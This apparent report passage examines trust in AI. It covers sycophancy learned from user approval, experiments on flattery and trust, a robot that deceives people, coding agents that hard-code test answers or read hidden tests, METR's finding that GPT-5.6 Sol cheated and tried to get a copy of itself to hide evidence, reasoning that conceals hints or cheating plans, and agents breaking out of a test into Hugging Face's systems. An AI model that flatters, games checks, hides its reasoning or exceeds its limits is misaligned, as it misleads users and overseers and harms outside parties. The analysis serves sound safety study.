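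RL then makes the better-rewarded answer more likely. Under one simple learning rule, each round of training multiplies the odds of praise by e raised to the difference in total reward. With w at 0.3, that difference is 0.1. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the odds after 20 rounds are e², or about 7.4 to 1. The model then praises the plan 88 per cent of the time, even though 60 of the 100 users liked the criticism.

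The timing of the ratings makes this worse, because users click the button within moments of reading the answer, long before they find out whether the food truck makes money. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) cites evidence that people asked to judge answers often favour sycophantic ones, and describes sycophancy as a common example of reward hacking. Without being more helpful, the model earns the approval that was supposed to indicate a helpful answer.

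### When agreement raises trust

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments on how flattery affects trust. The study first tested 11 language models, which on average endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The models were also given 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged that the writer was in the wrong, and they sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. An earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) states that the GPT-4o it tested dated from November 2024, so the tendency to flatter was present before the April update made it much more noticeable.

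The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute, such as a conflict with relatives, and read an answer that sided with either them or the other party. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

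Participants then rated their trust in the adviser's ability (for example, whether it was capable and dependable) and morality (for example, whether it was truthful and had integrity). The table shows the estimated effect of an approving answer compared with a disapproving one. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | Imagined dispute, adviser described as human or AI | Real conflict, live chat |
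|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morality | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

All these effects were statistically significant. In the live chat, trust was 8 to 9 per cent higher with the approving chatbot, a modest difference for a single conversation. The chatbot's approval had a larger effect on participants' belief that they were in the right, which was 25 per cent higher. In an exploratory analysis of letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval.

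The extra trust in the approving chatbot was not deserved. It had instructions to approve whatever it heard, and the other chatbot had instructions to disapprove, so neither verdict gave any information about who was right. People may also have trusted the disapproving chatbot less because they resented its criticism, which would explain part of the difference.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison, explaining that people often read neutral answers as approval. Their experiments therefore show that people trust a chatbot more if it takes their side than if it takes the other side, but not that making an ordinary chatbot more flattering raises trust in it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) has a design better suited to that question. Some participants made decisions without a chatbot, some talked to an ordinary one first, and some talked to one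 with an added instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

Participants often described the approving chatbot as objective, fair or honest. In the earlier version of the study, Cheng and colleagues report that people who talked to the disapproving chatbot described it this way about as often. Participants apparently mistook the approving chatbot's agreement for an independent opinion. People who were told that an answer came from an AI system instead of a person trusted it less, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much. A warning label could therefore lower trust without reducing the influence of the flattery.

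### When people notice the flattery

Carro's experiment, which predates the April update, found the opposite effect on trust. One hundred people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. For each, they gave their own answer, could then consult a chatbot, and gave a final answer. Half were given standard ChatGPT and half a version instructed to agree with them. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two. Forty-seven of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeable version.

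Half of each group learned the correct answer after each question. Among people who used the agreeable chatbot, reported trust fell significantly if they saw the correct answers (p = 0.0016) but not if they didn't (p = 0.26). They may therefore have lost trust more because of the chatbot's errors than because it agreed with them. Carro nevertheless argues that agreement alone caused distrust, and points to 16 people who had followed the agreeable chatbot throughout without seeing the correct answers. Fifteen of them said that its responses were unreliable or inaccurate, which means they had relied on the chatbot without trusting it. Twelve of the 16 blamed its tendency to agree with them.

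Losing trust in this chatbot was reasonable, since a person checking an answer gains nothing from hearing it repeated. But the experiment made the flattery unusually easy to spot. Carro describes the agreement as highly exaggerated. Carro also rejected the work of 70 other participants, in some cases because the chatbot had malfunctioned and given accurate answers instead of agreeable ones.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested the effects of agreement and praise separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots based on GPT-4o. Two of the chatbots adopted the person's opinion once they learned it, and the other two kept presenting both sides. One chatbot in each pair praised the person, and the other kept a neutral tone. The table shows how people rated each chatbot's authenticity on a scale from 1 to 7.

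| | Presents both sides | Adopts the person's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral tone** | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| **Praise** | 4.03 | 3.55 |

When the chatbot agreed with them, participants found the neutral version more authentic and the complimentary version less authentic. One participant compared the chatbot that praised and agreed with users to a "yes man". A man whose neutral chatbot agreed with him did not think it was programmed to agree, and supposed he had been "making good points".

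Sun and Wang found that perceived authenticity in turn affected trust, but the effect was small. Praise, through its effect on perceived authenticity, changed the effect of agreement on trust in the chatbot's competence by about 0.16 points on a 7-point scale. However, people also felt less irritation and resistance when the chatbot adopted their opinion, and a stronger sense of human contact when it praised them. Both responses were associated with higher trust. The study is good evidence that praise can make agreement seem less authentic, but weaker evidence about how much people end up trusting a flattering chatbot overall.

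These results are compatible if flattery reduces trust mainly when people recognise it. Carro's participants wanted a correct answer and got their own guess back, so the agreement was useless and easy to detect. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments wanted to know whether they had behaved badly, which they could not look up, and they welcomed approval. The comparison also matters, because Carro compared the flatterer with an ordinary chatbot and Cheng and colleagues compared it with a hostile one. Since the studies differ in all these ways, they cannot show which difference matters most. Measuring how sycophantic each person found the chatbot would help. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a questionnaire for this. Its developers tested it on samples of nearly 300 people each and also asked the first sample about trust.

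### Robots that gain from people's trust

A system whose reward depends on people's reactions can get more reward by influencing those reactions. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) worked out the theory of this for robots whose goals people have to infer from what they see. They use "trust" more narrowly than Lee and See do, to mean the assumption that a robot acts only to complete its task and never to influence what the person believes.

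In their main example, a robot and a person set a table in two rounds. In each round, one of them can carry up to two plates. Both want plates on the table, but each prefers the other to carry them:

robot's reward = plates on the table − 0.2 × (sum of the squares of its loads)

person's reward = plates on the table − 0.25 × (sum of the squares of their loads)

If the person knows how easy carrying is for the robot, the robot carries two plates in each round. It earns 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4 points, and the person earns 4 without carrying any. If the person doesn't know this, the robot brings one plate in the first round and then stops. A trusting person concludes that carrying must be hard for the robot and fetches two plates in the second round. Together they bring three plates instead of four. The robot now earns 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.8 points, and the person earns 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. The robot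 has gained 0.4 points by misleading the person, who has lost 2.

Suspicion helps only some people. Losey and Sadigh also calculated what happens when a person realises that the robot may be trying to mislead them. If the person is already fairly sure that carrying is easy for the robot, the trick fails and the robot carries all four plates. If they have little idea beforehand, they still end up carrying two. Chatbot users are often in the second position, because they ask for advice on matters they can't judge themselves.

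Influence of this kind can also benefit both sides. In one simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way to signal that its objective favoured saving effort. The person took on more of the work, and a combined measure of effort and distance from the goal fell for both of them.

Losey and Sadigh then tested the idea on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to move a cart and keep a simulated pole balanced on it. A virtual robot also pushed the cart. In five trials the robot always helped balance the pole, and in five others it began by deliberately unbalancing the pole. The robot's stated goals were to keep the pole upright and get the person more involved.

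The volunteers controlled the cart for significantly longer when the robot unbalanced the pole (p < 0.001), but the pole stayed upright for less of the time (p < 0.05). They also misjudged the robot. On a 7-point scale, their belief that it wanted to keep the pole upright averaged 5.60 for the helpful version and 3.45 for the disruptive one, yet they felt they understood the two about equally well (5.45 and 5.05, p = 0.38).

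The experiment was small, and the robot followed a simple prewritten rule, not one it had learned. The researchers didn't ask the volunteers how much they trusted it. But the experiment showed that a system can change people's behaviour by giving them a false belief about its aims, without making them feel less sure of themselves. Losey and Sadigh see a use for this in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much can stop patients from making an effort.

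The robot in the plate example plans its deception using a model of the person's beliefs. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that GPT-4o did the same, and the food truck example shows that it didn't need to. Training on approval strengthens whatever people approve of, including answers that make them think well of the chatbot for bad reasons. If users rate a chatbot higher because they trust it, training can raise their trust without making the chatbot more reliable, so high ratings are poor evidence that the trust is deserved.

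### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI restored the old version, but most of the other measures in its two accounts were promises or work in progress. It was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as grounds for stopping a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. It also planned to let some users try updates early, to announce even subtle changes, and to explain their known limitations.

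These measures address the failure in testing more directly than the incentive in training. OpenAI also said that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead of their immediate reactions when it uses feedback. This should help where users come to regret a flattering answer, as the owner of a failing food truck would. It may help less with personal advice, because someone who never apologises to a friend may never find out that the advice was bad. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to the approving chatbot, so a reward based on how often users come back could also encourage flattery. OpenAI also plans to let users choose between several personalities, but some people will choose the one that agrees with them.

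The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested for flattery between March and August 2025 included GPT-5, a successor to GPT-4o. But the averages above cover all 11 models, so they don't show whether GPT-5 flattered people less than GPT-4o did. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* randomly assigned participants a chatbot based on GPT-4o or the later GPT-5.2, which allows a comparison of the two models' effects on people.

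*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that differences between models on tests of their answers don't establish how users experience the models. It therefore compares four versions of a chatbot, from objective to strongly sycophantic, both on published tests and in conversation with people. Sun and Wang's results suggest why both measurements are needed. People became suspicious of a chatbot that agreed with them when it also praised them. If a developer removed the compliments but left the agreement, users would complain less and have more trouble telling that the chatbot was still repeating their opinions.

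## AI agents that cheat or exceed their instructions

Training on users' approval taught GPT-4o to flatter. Developers of coding agents can instead base the reward on whether the code passes tests. But tests check only part of what a user wants, and an agent can learn to pass them without completing the task. The user sees that the tests pass, so they may not discover the problem until the code fails months later.

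### Passing the tests without doing the task

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Leap years must be divisible by 4, and those ending in 00 must also be divisible by 400. The tests check 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. The agent can implement the rule, or it can hard-code the right answers for those four years and return "no" for every other year. Both versions pass all four tests and earn the same reward, but the hard-coded one wrongly returns "no" for 2028.

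Training can even favour the list over the rule. Suppose the agent earns 1 point if every test passes and nothing otherwise. The list always passes, but the agent makes a mistake in 30 per cent of its attempts to write the rule, so the expected reward is 1 for the list and 0.7 for the rule. Under the simple learning rule from the food truck example, each round of training multiplies the odds of writing a list by e to the power of 0.3, or about 1.35. An agent that starts by writing lists in 1 per cent of its attempts will write them in about 80 per cent after 20 rounds.

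Designers can respond by testing other years and hiding those tests from the agent. The list then fails, so the rule earns more reward. But an agent that finds the hidden tests, or changes the program that marks its work, can earn the full reward again. This goes beyond taking a shortcut, because the agent has interfered with parts of the system that the user never asked it to touch.

An ordinary mistake can look much the same to a user as reward hacking. An agent might forget the exception for century years and treat every fourth year as a leap year. If the tests leave out 1900, this code also passes, but it will give the wrong answer for 2100. More tests would help with the mistake, because each new test brings passing code closer to what the user asked for. They help less with reward hacking, since an agent that has learned to work around tests may work around the new ones too. A mistake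 gives the user reason to doubt the agent's skill, while reward hacking also gives them reason to doubt the tests that seemed to confirm it.

### Measuring a model that cheats

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR usually measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

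METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallowed, to get a better result. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

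The estimated time horizon depended mostly on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because, after excluding the cheating attempts, METR had no data for several of the long tasks that distinguish a good model from a very good one. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

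How evaluators count cheating can greatly change their estimate of a model's 50 per cent horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves 6 honestly, fails 4 honestly and cheats successfully on 10. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent, so its horizon is probably shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 per cent and the horizon is probably longer. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent, based on half as much data.

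For someone deciding whether to rely on the model, the lowest figure is the most relevant, because a task on which the model cheated remains undone. But this figure depends on METR catching the cheating. Any attempt that slipped through would count as a success and make the model look more reliable than it is. Users are in a worse position than METR if all they see is the test results:

share of passing work that is genuine = honest passes / (honest passes + undetected cheats)

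In the example, 16 of the 20 attempts pass, but only 6 of those 16 (37.5 per cent) are genuine. A user who trusted the model based on its 80 per cent pass rate would trust it far too much.

Users cannot apply METR's results directly to their own work. METR believes that the instructions and the surrounding software influence how often a model cheats, so the rate may be higher or lower in an office than in the evaluation. A 50 per cent horizon would be a poor basis for trust even without cheating, because the model fails half the tasks of that length.

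METR nevertheless judged, from the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but also that readers should not mistake the evaluation for robust formal oversight. People who rely on a model because an outside organisation tested it therefore also have to trust the arrangements between the tester and the developer.

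Although the model cheated often, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly it misbehaved and by OpenAI's willingness to report incidents, since both suggest that the company would also detect something worse. METR would be more worried by a future model that seemed to behave much better, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. Some of the incidents that OpenAI reported hinted at this, including ones in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Fewer unpleasant surprises would normally justify more trust, but if a model has learned to avoid detection, they could also mean that people have stopped noticing its misbehaviour.

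### What developers say about trust

Programmers see more of this behaviour than most people. In its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, asked how much they trusted the accuracy of the output from AI tools in their development work. Of the 33,244 people who answered, 3.1 per cent trusted it highly and 29.6 per cent somewhat, while 26.1 per cent distrusted it somewhat and 19.6 per cent highly.

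The share of developers who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43 per cent in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, to 33 per cent in 2025. ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI* reports that distrust rose from 31 to 46 per cent over the same period. Yet the share of developers using AI rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 62 per cent in 2024 and 79 per cent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

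These figures show that developers' trust in the tools fell as their reliance on them rose. Developers may have used the tools because they saved time, because employers expected it or because the mistakes were easy to fix. New users may also have been more sceptical than the early enthusiasts, which could lower average trust even if nobody changed their mind.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) replaced the question about accuracy with one about how much people trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work. The 14,304 people who answered chose from a new set of options.

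| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports that trust rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 87 per cent in 2026, adding up the four 2026 answers that express some trust. The two figures aren't comparable because the questions and answer options changed. A developer who checks every line might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their opinion.

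The most popular answer also probably does not describe trust in Lee and See's sense, which requires uncertainty. A developer who can easily verify the output has removed most of that uncertainty. Only 23 per cent of respondents said they trusted AI for many tasks.

Figures for AI use have a similar problem. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow asked about AI tools in the "development process" until 2025, but about AI tools or agents "in your role at work" in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 65.9 per cent of respondents used coding assistants or agents and 17.2 per cent used no AI tools, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. Of those who used assistants or agents, 73 per cent did so daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

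Developers seem to vary their reliance with the task. In 2026, they mainly used AI to write code in areas they already knew (67 per cent) and to find and fix errors (61 per cent). Only 20 per cent used it to deploy, run or repair systems that customers were using. People can spot a bad suggestion more easily in familiar code, and a mistake there usually does less damage than one in a running system. Lee and See recommend this kind of specific trust, although the surveys can't show whether developers rely on AI for the right tasks.

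In the 2025 survey, two-thirds of respondents reported problems with "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and 45 per cent found that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Sixteen per cent had trouble understanding how or why the code worked. Among those who used agents, 69 per cent agreed that the agents had made them more productive, but only 38 per cent agreed that the agents had improved the quality of their code.

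None of these answers separates reward hacking from ordinary mistakes. Both the list of four years and the rule without its exception for centuries are "almost right", and a developer who finds the wrong answer may never learn which kind of fault caused it. Stack Overflow did not offer an option for agents that tamper with tests or exceed their instructions. The low trust in 2025 may therefore reflect clumsy code, cheating or something unrelated to the code, such as dislike of the companies that sell AI tools. The respondents were volunteers, recruited mainly through Stack Overflow's website, blog and mailing list, so they may not represent developers in general.

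### Distrusting the code but not checking it

A survey of 1,149 developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, suggests that low trust does not always lead to careful checking. Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* reports that only 4 per cent fully trusted AI-generated code to work correctly, and 61 per cent said that it often looked correct but was not reliable. Yet only 48 per cent fully agreed that they always checked it before adding it to a project.

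Sonar benefits if developers worry about unchecked code, so its figures need some caution. But the effort of reviewing code is a plausible reason for the gap. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 38 per cent in the same survey found reviewing AI-generated code more laborious than reviewing code written by people. A developer who delegates a task to save an hour gains nothing if checking the result takes an hour.

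Large companies face the same choice on a larger scale. Libnanews' *Developers* reports that Uber now assigns agents more than 70 per cent of its change requests, though the requests vary greatly in size and people still approve some of the work. As agents write more code, the company needs either more reviewers or a way to decide which changes don't need human review.

### A model of trusting and checking

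Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, use game theory to work out when checking an AI system is worthwhile. They define trust as checking less often, which, unlike an attitude, can be observed. In Lee and See's terms, they are modelling reliance, so a developer who distrusts the code but doesn't read it would count as trusting.

In the model, a user deals with the same developer over several rounds. The developer builds either a safe system, which costs more, or an unsafe one, for which it may have to pay a penalty. Each user follows one of five strategies. Some always use the system and never check it, and some never use it. Others check every round and stop using the system after an unsafe result. A fourth group checks every round until it has seen several safe results in a row, and then checks only occasionally. A fifth group checks less often after a run of unsafe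 results, when it has given up on the system.

For users who become more trusting, the average payoff per round with a safe developer is:

payoff = benefit − share of rounds checked × cost of a check

Bashir and colleagues run their simulations for 10 rounds and set the benefit of a safe system at 4. Some users check every round until they have seen 3 safe results in a row, then check with a probability of one in four. If the first three results are safe, these users check an average of 3 + 7 × 0.25 = 4.75 rounds out of 10, about half as many as people who check every time.

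An unsafe system gives its user a payoff of −0.8 per round instead of 4. Users who check get this payoff only in the first round, because they then stop using the system. It averages −0.08 per round over ten rounds, but the model still subtracts a penalty for watching the developer in case it improves. The table shows the payoffs when the penalty for checking is 0.1 and when it is 1.

| User's strategy | Safe system, cheap checks | Unsafe system, cheap checks | Safe system, expensive checks | Unsafe system, expensive checks |
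|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use, never check | 4 | −0.8 | 4 | −0.8 |
| Check every round | 3.9 | −0.18 | 3 | −1.08 |
| Check less after safe results | 3.95 | −0.18 | 3.53 | −1.08 |
| Check less after unsafe results | 3.9 | −0.13 | 3 | −0.56 |
| Never use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When checking lowers a user's payoff only slightly, users who check less after safe results end up 0.05 worse off than those who never check if the developer is safe, and 0.62 better off if the developer is unsafe. On average, they do better than users who never check if more than about 7 per cent of developers are unsafe. If each check lowers the payoff by 0.5, that threshold rises to about 52 per cent. If each check lowers it by 1, they do worse than users who never check even when every developer is unsafe, so skipping the checks is a reasonable decision for each user, whatever that user thinks of the system.

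Widespread trust also changes what developers gain from being careful. In the simulations, a developer earns 4 per round from a user who adopts its system. Safety reduces this by 0.5, to 3.5. With a penalty of only 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 from users who never check, but 0.39 from users who check and leave after the first round. If all users are of these two kinds, developers earn more by being safe as long as at least 11 or 12 per cent of users check. Their checking protects the other users, who can trust the system without reading any of its output.

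That protection is unstable because everyone would prefer somebody else to do the checking. Bashir and colleagues simulated what happens as users and developers copy whichever strategies earn the most. With low checking costs, nearly all developers became safe. At a cost of 0.5, the population cycled. Users stopped checking once most systems were safe, developers then cut back on safety, and vigilant users became common again. At a cost of 1, users at first adopted AI without checking, developers took advantage of this, and most users eventually gave it up.

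The model has three lasting outcomes. In the first, developers build unsafe systems and nobody uses them. In the second, people widely use unsafe systems, which can last only if an unsafe system is still better than none. In the third, systems are safe and widely used. Bashir and colleagues find that this third outcome requires a penalty greater than the cost of safety, and a cost of checking low enough that users can check at least occasionally. They conclude that policymakers should keep the cost of checking low, for example by requiring transparency.

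Two assumptions limit how far the model applies to agents that cheat. The first is that a check always reveals whether the system is safe, but checking the leap-year function with the original four tests would reveal nothing. The second is that a developer's system is either always safe or always unsafe, so after three good results, later checks never reveal anything new. An agent that cheats only in hard tasks, or only when it does not detect a test, would pass the first three checks and then face less scrutiny from the user. This is a practical concern because METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation it was in.

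### Asking the agent what it did

Reading an agent's own account of its work takes much less effort than reviewing its code. Reasoning models seem to make this easy because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. But while the reward bars in the strategy game displayed the numbers that the agent compared, a language model's explanation is more text from the same model, and it may leave out what determined the answer.

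In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how often models mention in their reasoning the hints they have used. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. In some versions, the user mentioned that a professor favoured a certain answer. In others, data attached to the question contained the correct answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, it had evidently used it, and the researchers checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

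The accounts that left out the hint were longer, on average, than those that mentioned it. Someone who judged accounts by their detail would have had more confidence in the misleading ones.

In another experiment, the researchers used RL to reward models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints on nearly every question. In five of the six training environments, they mentioned using them less than 2 per cent of the time, and sometimes they argued for the wrong answer instead. The exercises were artificial multiple-choice questions, so the percentages may not apply to coding agents or newer models.

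They can still illustrate how little a clean account is worth. Suppose an agent cheats on 20 per cent of its tasks, so that a user has reason to be 80 per cent confident in any one result. The user then reads an explanation that mentions no cheating:

chance that the work is honest = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × share of cheating left unmentioned)

If the agent always admitted to cheating, an account that mentioned none would raise the chance of honest work to 100 per cent. If it admits to 25 per cent of its cheating, the chance rises only to 84 per cent, and if it admits to 2 per cent, to 80.3 per cent. A user who becomes much more confident than this is responding to the quality of the writing. Similarly, at the dry riverbed, a false explanation kept people's ratings of the robot as high as a true one did. A chatbot that learned partly from users' approval may also have learned to write accounts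 that people find convincing.

If an agent admits that it changed a test to make its code pass, the user knows where to look. An agent's written reasoning can also help developers find cheating, and researchers have considered penalising agents when that reasoning contains plans to cheat. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with coding agents in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Under strong penalties, the agents learned to keep the plans out of their reasoning and went on cheating. METR credits OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning this way, because doing so would pressure the model to conceal its intentions.

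An agent's account of its work can still be useful if the user treats it as a list of claims to check. For example, the statement "I tested the function on 50 years that were not in the original tests" is useful if the agent supplies the tests and the user can run them. A general assurance that the code is robust doesn't give the user anything specific to check.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

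In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated from one another. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

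The agents' task involved hacking, but they went far beyond the permitted targets. They treated the scoring system as something to investigate, as with the hidden tests in METR's evaluation, but this time their actions affected a company outside the experiment. The behaviour was unexpected and bad, so people had good reason to lose some trust in the agents and in OpenAI's ability to contain them. It gave them much less reason to change their opinion of a navigation program or a medical scanner, though someone with a single opinion of "AI" may think less of all of them.

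Public attitudes to AI were unfavourable before the break-in. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has repeatedly asked whether people are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 50 per cent in 2025. In June 2026, a month before the break-in, it was 52 per cent, according to Tech Trenches. Only 9 per cent were more excited, the lowest figure since Pew began asking.

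The large increase in concern therefore came between 2021 and 2023, and any later change can be measured against the June 2026 level. Use of AI had continued to grow, much as it had among programmers. Tech Trenches also cites a May 2026 Gallup survey of American workers, in which 15 per cent used AI at work every day, up from 4 per cent in 2023.

Even if concern rose in the next poll, that would not show that the break-in caused the rise. AI was the leading reason that American employers gave for announced job cuts in the spring and summer of 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a consultancy whose figures Tech Trenches reports. Losing a job to AI, or fearing to, could easily affect people's feelings about it more than an attack on a company that many of them had never heard of. Pew's question combines all of these concerns, and it measures concern and excitement rather than whether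 people would rely on a particular system.

Small changes may also be due to chance. If two polls each question 1,000 randomly chosen people and about half give a certain answer, the difference between the polls has a margin of error of more than 4 percentage points. A rise from 52 to 55 per cent could therefore occur without any change in public opinion. Polls that ask different questions are also hard to compare, as the Stack Overflow surveys show. People asked whether AI worries them and people asked whether it will do more harm than good may give different answers on the same day.

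A better study would survey the same people before and after the incident and compare those who had heard of it with those who had not. People who follow technology news might still differ from the rest in other ways. An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly choosing who reads a description of the break-in before answering, but it would measure the effect of the description rather than of weeks of news coverage.

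Stack Overflow's 2026 survey offers a partial substitute because it happened to be open when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Libnanews reports that the survey ran from 23 June to 5 August. Stack Overflow has promised to release the full data set. If it includes the date of each response, researchers could compare answers to the same trust question from before and after the disclosure. They would have to allow for possible differences between early and late respondents. They would also miss any effect of METR's findings about the agents, which appeared three weeks after the survey closed.
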